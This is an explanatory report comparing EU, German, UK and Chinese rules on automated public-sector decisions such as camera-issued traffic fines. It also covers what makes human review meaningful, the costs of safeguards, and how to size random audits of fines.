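The European Union, Germany, the United Kingdom and China all limit what a public body may automate, but they apply different tests. The EU and UK rules depend on whether a person was genuinely involved, the German rule on whether the decision requires judgement, and the Chinese rule on whether the authority checked the evidence. None of them specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how many mistakes she may miss, so the quality of review depends largely on the safeguards an authority adds itself.

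### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person, as a fine does, or affect her in a similarly serious way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Drivers have no contract with the traffic authority and are unlikely to consent to a fine, so the authority needs such a law to issue fines automatically.

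For automated decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own account and to contest the decision. It sets no such minimum for decisions that a law authorises. The preamble mentions human intervention for these too, but it is not binding by itself, so lawmakers have some freedom. Under Spain's decree on automatic labour notices, for instance, disputed facts go to an inspector.

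A separate EU directive of 2016 covers personal data that police and prosecutors use in criminal matters. It also prohibits harmful automated decisions unless a law authorises them, and that law must provide at least a right to human intervention. Whether the directive or the GDPR applies to a camera fine depends partly on who issues the fine and on whether EU law treats the offence as criminal.

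Neither law defines "solely". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to meet her payments, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving the score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. Had the court accepted that argument, she could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision and the lender would not have known how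 the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies flags to a police force. If officers fine almost everyone the software flags, the flag may be the real decision, even though an officer signs each fine. But the judgment concerned contracts, and the court did not say how closely a recipient must follow a score before the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A high approval rate alone would not prove that officers had relied on the flags that heavily, and a force that rejected one case in seven, as Victoria's does, would have a good defence.

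### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the aim as moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. Under one change, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports an objection from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, who fears that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it.

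The member states' drafts were more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the next draft, explains that this draft keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions and eases only the test of whether a contract makes automation necessary.

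The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22. That is weak evidence that the April wording survived, because other clauses moved in and out of the drafts. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes one on AI training that the Council moved to the preamble in May and restored to the main text in September.

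Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In mid-November Parliament was still discussing the package, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

Easing the contract test would change little for fines, because a public body would still need a law. Changes to people's right to see their data could matter more. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the proposals to four past workplace cases. In one of them, Uber drivers had used the right of access to obtain information about automated decisions. The researchers expect this would become harder, because a company could refuse a request made to gather evidence for a dispute. A motorist who requested the software's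 records to contest a fine might also be refused.

Other parts of the drafts treat public bodies more strictly. The package would let some organisations process people's data without telling them how, but a May draft ruled this out for dealings with public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

### What the AI Act covers

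Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Baum and Laux point out that this differs from Article 22, which lawyers widely read as requiring a human step before a decision. Article 14 requires that the person be able to correct the system. An official who considers each case but cannot stop a faulty program might therefore satisfy Article 22 but would not satisfy Article 14.

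*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a similar rule in the European Commission's draft guidelines: a supplier cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can check whether someone was assigned and trained, but can hardly tell whether that person would notice a mistake. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

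The Act applies these duties only to high-risk systems, and its list of them, Annex III, leaves out much of the enforcement software in use.

| Use of the software | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to reduce or reclaim essential welfare benefits | High-risk, if the software counts as AI |
| Profiling people during criminal investigations | High-risk |
| Finding undeclared property in administrative tax cases | Probably not high-risk, since the preamble keeps such systems out of the police category |
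| Detecting phones and seatbelts on the road | Probably not high-risk, because the list has no entry for it |
| Checking farm subsidies by satellite | Unclear, since a subsidy may not be an "essential" benefit |
| Ranking restaurants for inspection | Probably not high-risk |

The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act covers welfare agencies less fully than it appears to. Robodebt's income averaging and Michigan's decision trees would probably not count as AI, although both did more damage than many systems that learn from data. The GDPR does not have this gap, because Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind.

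The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027. The Council adopted that law on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and Bauer says it took effect on 27 July. The duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Recipients of notices might use this right, but the amending law delayed it too, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

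### Germany, the United Kingdom and China

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor room to judge whether a vague legal term applies. A fee that follows directly from a vehicle's weight could meet the second condition, but a permit that the authority "may" grant could not. Another section requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the automatic procedure would have missed.

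The German rule covers only fully automated acts and sets no standard for an official who approves a computer's draft without reading it. The Act also does not apply to fines for minor offences, including most traffic offences. A different statute governs those and lets the authority decide whether to pursue an offence at all. That discretion is a reason to keep an official involved, because someone must be able to decide that a case is not worth a fine.

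The UK, by contrast, has loosened its limits. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided that they tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and have somebody review it if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Software that checked seatbelt photographs against a list of medical exemptions would probably fall under those limits.

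These rules do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The Act leaves largely open what counts as such involvement, although ministers can define it further by regulation. The change makes it easier for enforcement bodies to replace validation with review only when someone objects.

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in the version in force since July 2021, regulates evidence from automatic monitoring equipment such as roadside cameras. The authority must have the equipment checked legally and technically, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and publish its location. It must then review whether each record of an offence is true, clear, complete and accurate. A record that it has not reviewed, or that fails the review, cannot support a penalty.

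The law also requires the authority to inform people promptly and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond. Prompt notice would have helped the drivers in Perth who incurred several fines before the first letter arrived. Unlike the British rules, the Chinese rule also protects people who never object. But it does not require a person to carry out the review, or specify how thorough the review must be or whether the reviewer should look beyond the photograph.

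### A fine approved in four seconds

Suppose a camera photographs a driver holding a black wallet, and the software flags her for using a phone. An employee of the company that runs the cameras looks at the image for four seconds and clicks "approve". The authority's computer then mails the fine, and nobody at the authority has seen the case.

| Rule | Does the approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the employee judged the image and was free to reject it. If her click was a formality, the authority needs a law authorising automatic fines |
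| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | They probably do not apply to phone cameras, and the high-risk duties start only in December 2027 |
| German law | Probably not, because a private company made the decision |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Yes, if her involvement was meaningful. If not, the fine can still be lawful, but the authority must offer the safeguards |
| Chinese Administrative Penalty Law, Article 41 | Probably not, because the authority itself must review the record |

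A reviewer may need only four seconds to check a clear picture of a phone held to an ear. An average of four seconds is more worrying, since it means reviewing 900 images an hour. If the reviewer also rejected almost none of them while an audit found errors in a tenth, her approval would look like rubber-stamping. The GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the authority should keep records of viewing times and rejections.

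German courts have been strict about the use of private contractors in enforcement. In January 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled against a parking fine because an employee of a private company had recorded the offence, a task the court reserved for the state. By that standard, a contractor's approval of an automated finding would be inadequate even if the contractor had reviewed it carefully.

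The authority could also follow the law and still fine the driver wrongly. An attentive official might carry out a meaningful review, studying the picture for a minute, and honestly mistake the wallet for a phone.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The table assumes an authority whose reviewers check 150,000 flags a year and issue 100,000 fines of €200 each. All the costs are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Rough cost |
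|---|---|---|
| Authority and time to override | Reviewers approve flags as a formality | 1,100 hours a year to spend 30 seconds on each flag instead of four |
| Test cases with known answers | Nobody knows how many false flags reviewers approve | 25 hours a year to review 3,000 test images |
| Random audit of issued fines | Wrong fines stand because nobody contests them | 100 hours for 300 fines at 20 minutes each |
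| Random audit of cleared cases | The software misses offences | 83 hours for 10,000 images at 30 seconds each |
| Published figures for every stage | Outsiders cannot tell whether review works | About a week's work a year |
| Suspending the penalty during an objection | People pay or lose a licence before anyone hears them | About €7,000 a year in interest, if 6% object for six weeks and money costs 5% a year |
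| Reopening all similar cases | Only people who object get a correction | About 420 hours for 5,000 fines at five minutes each, plus refunds |
| A way to halt the system | A known fault keeps producing fines | About 3,800 fines not issued during a two-week halt |

Reviewers' time is the largest expense, and it is wasted if they are not free to disagree with the software. Rejecting a flag should take no more work than approving it, but with the benefits tool Avola it took more. A company paid for each fine has a reason to approve doubtful images, so the authority should pay for each image checked, whatever the outcome.

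Baum and Laux also argue that system designers have to plan for the possibility that the same person is both a required step in each decision and the one meant to oversee the process. A reviewer who approves hundreds of images an hour is badly placed to notice that her own approvals have become careless, so somebody else should check her results.

Test cases give that person something to measure. In the four-second example, if the employee had rejected 95 of 100 false test images at her usual speed, the authority would have good evidence that she was judging them. If she had rejected only 20, it would be hard to argue that her involvement was meaningful.

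Published figures should show how many cases the software flagged, how many the contractor and the authority each rejected, how many fines people contested, and why fines were withdrawn. In New South Wales, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the published rejection rate covers all the human checks or only the last one. However, an authority can make its published withdrawal rate look better by refusing valid objections. External audit results are harder to manipulate.

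### What an audit of 300 fines can show

An audit starts by choosing fines at random, including those that people paid without complaint. If a share *p* of all fines are wrong, the chance that 300 random ones contain no error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1% and lower when *p* is higher. Finding no error in 300 fines therefore supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence.

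Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to get the same answer. Three divided by 300 is 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 fines without an error. The total number of fines hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for a program with 100,000 fines as for one with a million.

| Wrong fines found among 300 | Error rate supported at 95% confidence |
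|---|---|
| 0 | Below about 1.0% |
| 1 | Below about 1.6% |
| 2 | Below about 2.1% |
| 3 | Below about 2.6% |

An authority should not treat a single error as failure. Even if only 0.3% of its fines were wrong, it would find at least one error in about 59% of such audits.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong fine. If they see only the photograph, they may mistake the wallet for a phone just as the reviewer did. If they notice only half of the wrong fines and find none in 300, they have shown only that the rate of wrong fines is below about 2%. The table therefore allows 20 minutes for each fine, to give them time to look up exemptions and contact the driver. The auditors should also not know which images the original reviewer found difficult.

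A good overall result can hide a high error rate in a small group. If only 30 of the 300 fines came from one region and none was wrong, the error rate there could still be almost 10%. An authority that wants the 1% assurance for phone fines and seatbelt fines separately needs to check 300 of each. It also needs a new sample after a major software update, because the earlier result applies only to the previous version.

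Auditors need a much larger sample to check cleared cases. If they looked at 300 cleared vehicles in Victoria and found no offender, the software could still be missing more than eight offenders per 1,000 vehicles, while the police fine six per 1,000.

### Correcting mistakes that have already gone out

Baum and Laux distinguish oversight that can stop a decision before it takes effect from periodic review, such as a weekly audit, which can only improve later decisions. If an audit discovers a fault in March, the people fined because of it in February still need the authority to reopen their cases.

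Under Robodebt, a tribunal rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the department kept applying it to everyone else. The most direct remedy is to reopen every similar case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends an impartial second look with published timelines and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. If a driver shows that the software mistook a particular wallet for a phone, the authority may need to recheck only images that look alike, whereas proof that the camera's certificate had expired puts every fine from that camera in doubt.

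The authority has to record the software version, camera, score and rule behind each fine so that it can find similar cases. Victoria could not say with certainty which version its cameras were running, which would make such a search difficult. Keeping these records conflicts with privacy, although a version number and a score reveal much less than a photograph. Refunds are the most visible cost, but they return money that the authority should not have collected.

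Suspending the penalty protects people while they wait for a decision on their objection. Drivers in Western Australia reportedly lost their licences because of passengers' seatbelts, and Michigan intercepted tax refunds from people who had learned of the accusation too late. The authority loses little income through the delay. A more serious problem is that some dangerous drivers would object only to stay on the road longer. An authority could reduce that risk by deciding objections about licences first, or by letting a court refuse to suspend the penalty in exceptional cases.

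A way to halt the system is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Michigan's director turned off automatic fraud findings after staff warned her, but by then the system had been running for almost two years. A rule agreed in advance would make it harder to delay a halt. For example, the authority could stop issuing fines if an audit of 300 fines found that four or more were wrong.

If only 0.3% of fines were wrong, this rule would trigger a needless halt in about one in 75 audits. It would stop the system in about a third of audits if 1% were wrong, and in about 98% if 3% were wrong. The authority can move the limit, depending on whether it is more concerned about wrong fines or missed offences. The person who applies the rule should not have a budget that depends on income from fines, and should be able to stop the system without the vendor's cooperation. Enforcement could continue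 during a halt, with an official checking every flag until the vendor had fixed the fault.

### Do the safeguards cancel the savings?

Test images, audits and reopened cases use some of the staff time that automated inspection saves. In the example, the two audits, the test cases and the published figures take about 250 hours a year, and careful review takes another 1,100. The routine total is about 1,350 hours, compared with about 33,000 hours to investigate all 100,000 fines for 20 minutes each. At €40 an hour, the routine work costs €54,000, less than 0.3% of the €20 million in fines.

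The manager's objection is stronger for small programs, because an audit needs the same size sample even when there are fewer fines. Glancing at every notice that the town of Sant Cugat produced in six months would take about 37 hours, while a thorough audit of 300 would take 100. A town of that size should probably check every notice this way, and several towns could share an occasional audit.

Auditing a sample takes much less work than checking every case, but it measures errors without preventing most of them. If 1% of the 100,000 fines are wrong, an audit of 300 will find about three of them, and roughly 1,000 people will have received a wrong fine. The audit can still help the authority decide whether a further check is worth the money. Having a second official look at every fine for 30 seconds would take about 830 hours. If an audit found 15 wrong fines among 300, about 5,000 of the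 year's fines would probably be wrong. A second official who caught half of them would spend about 20 minutes for each wrong fine prevented.
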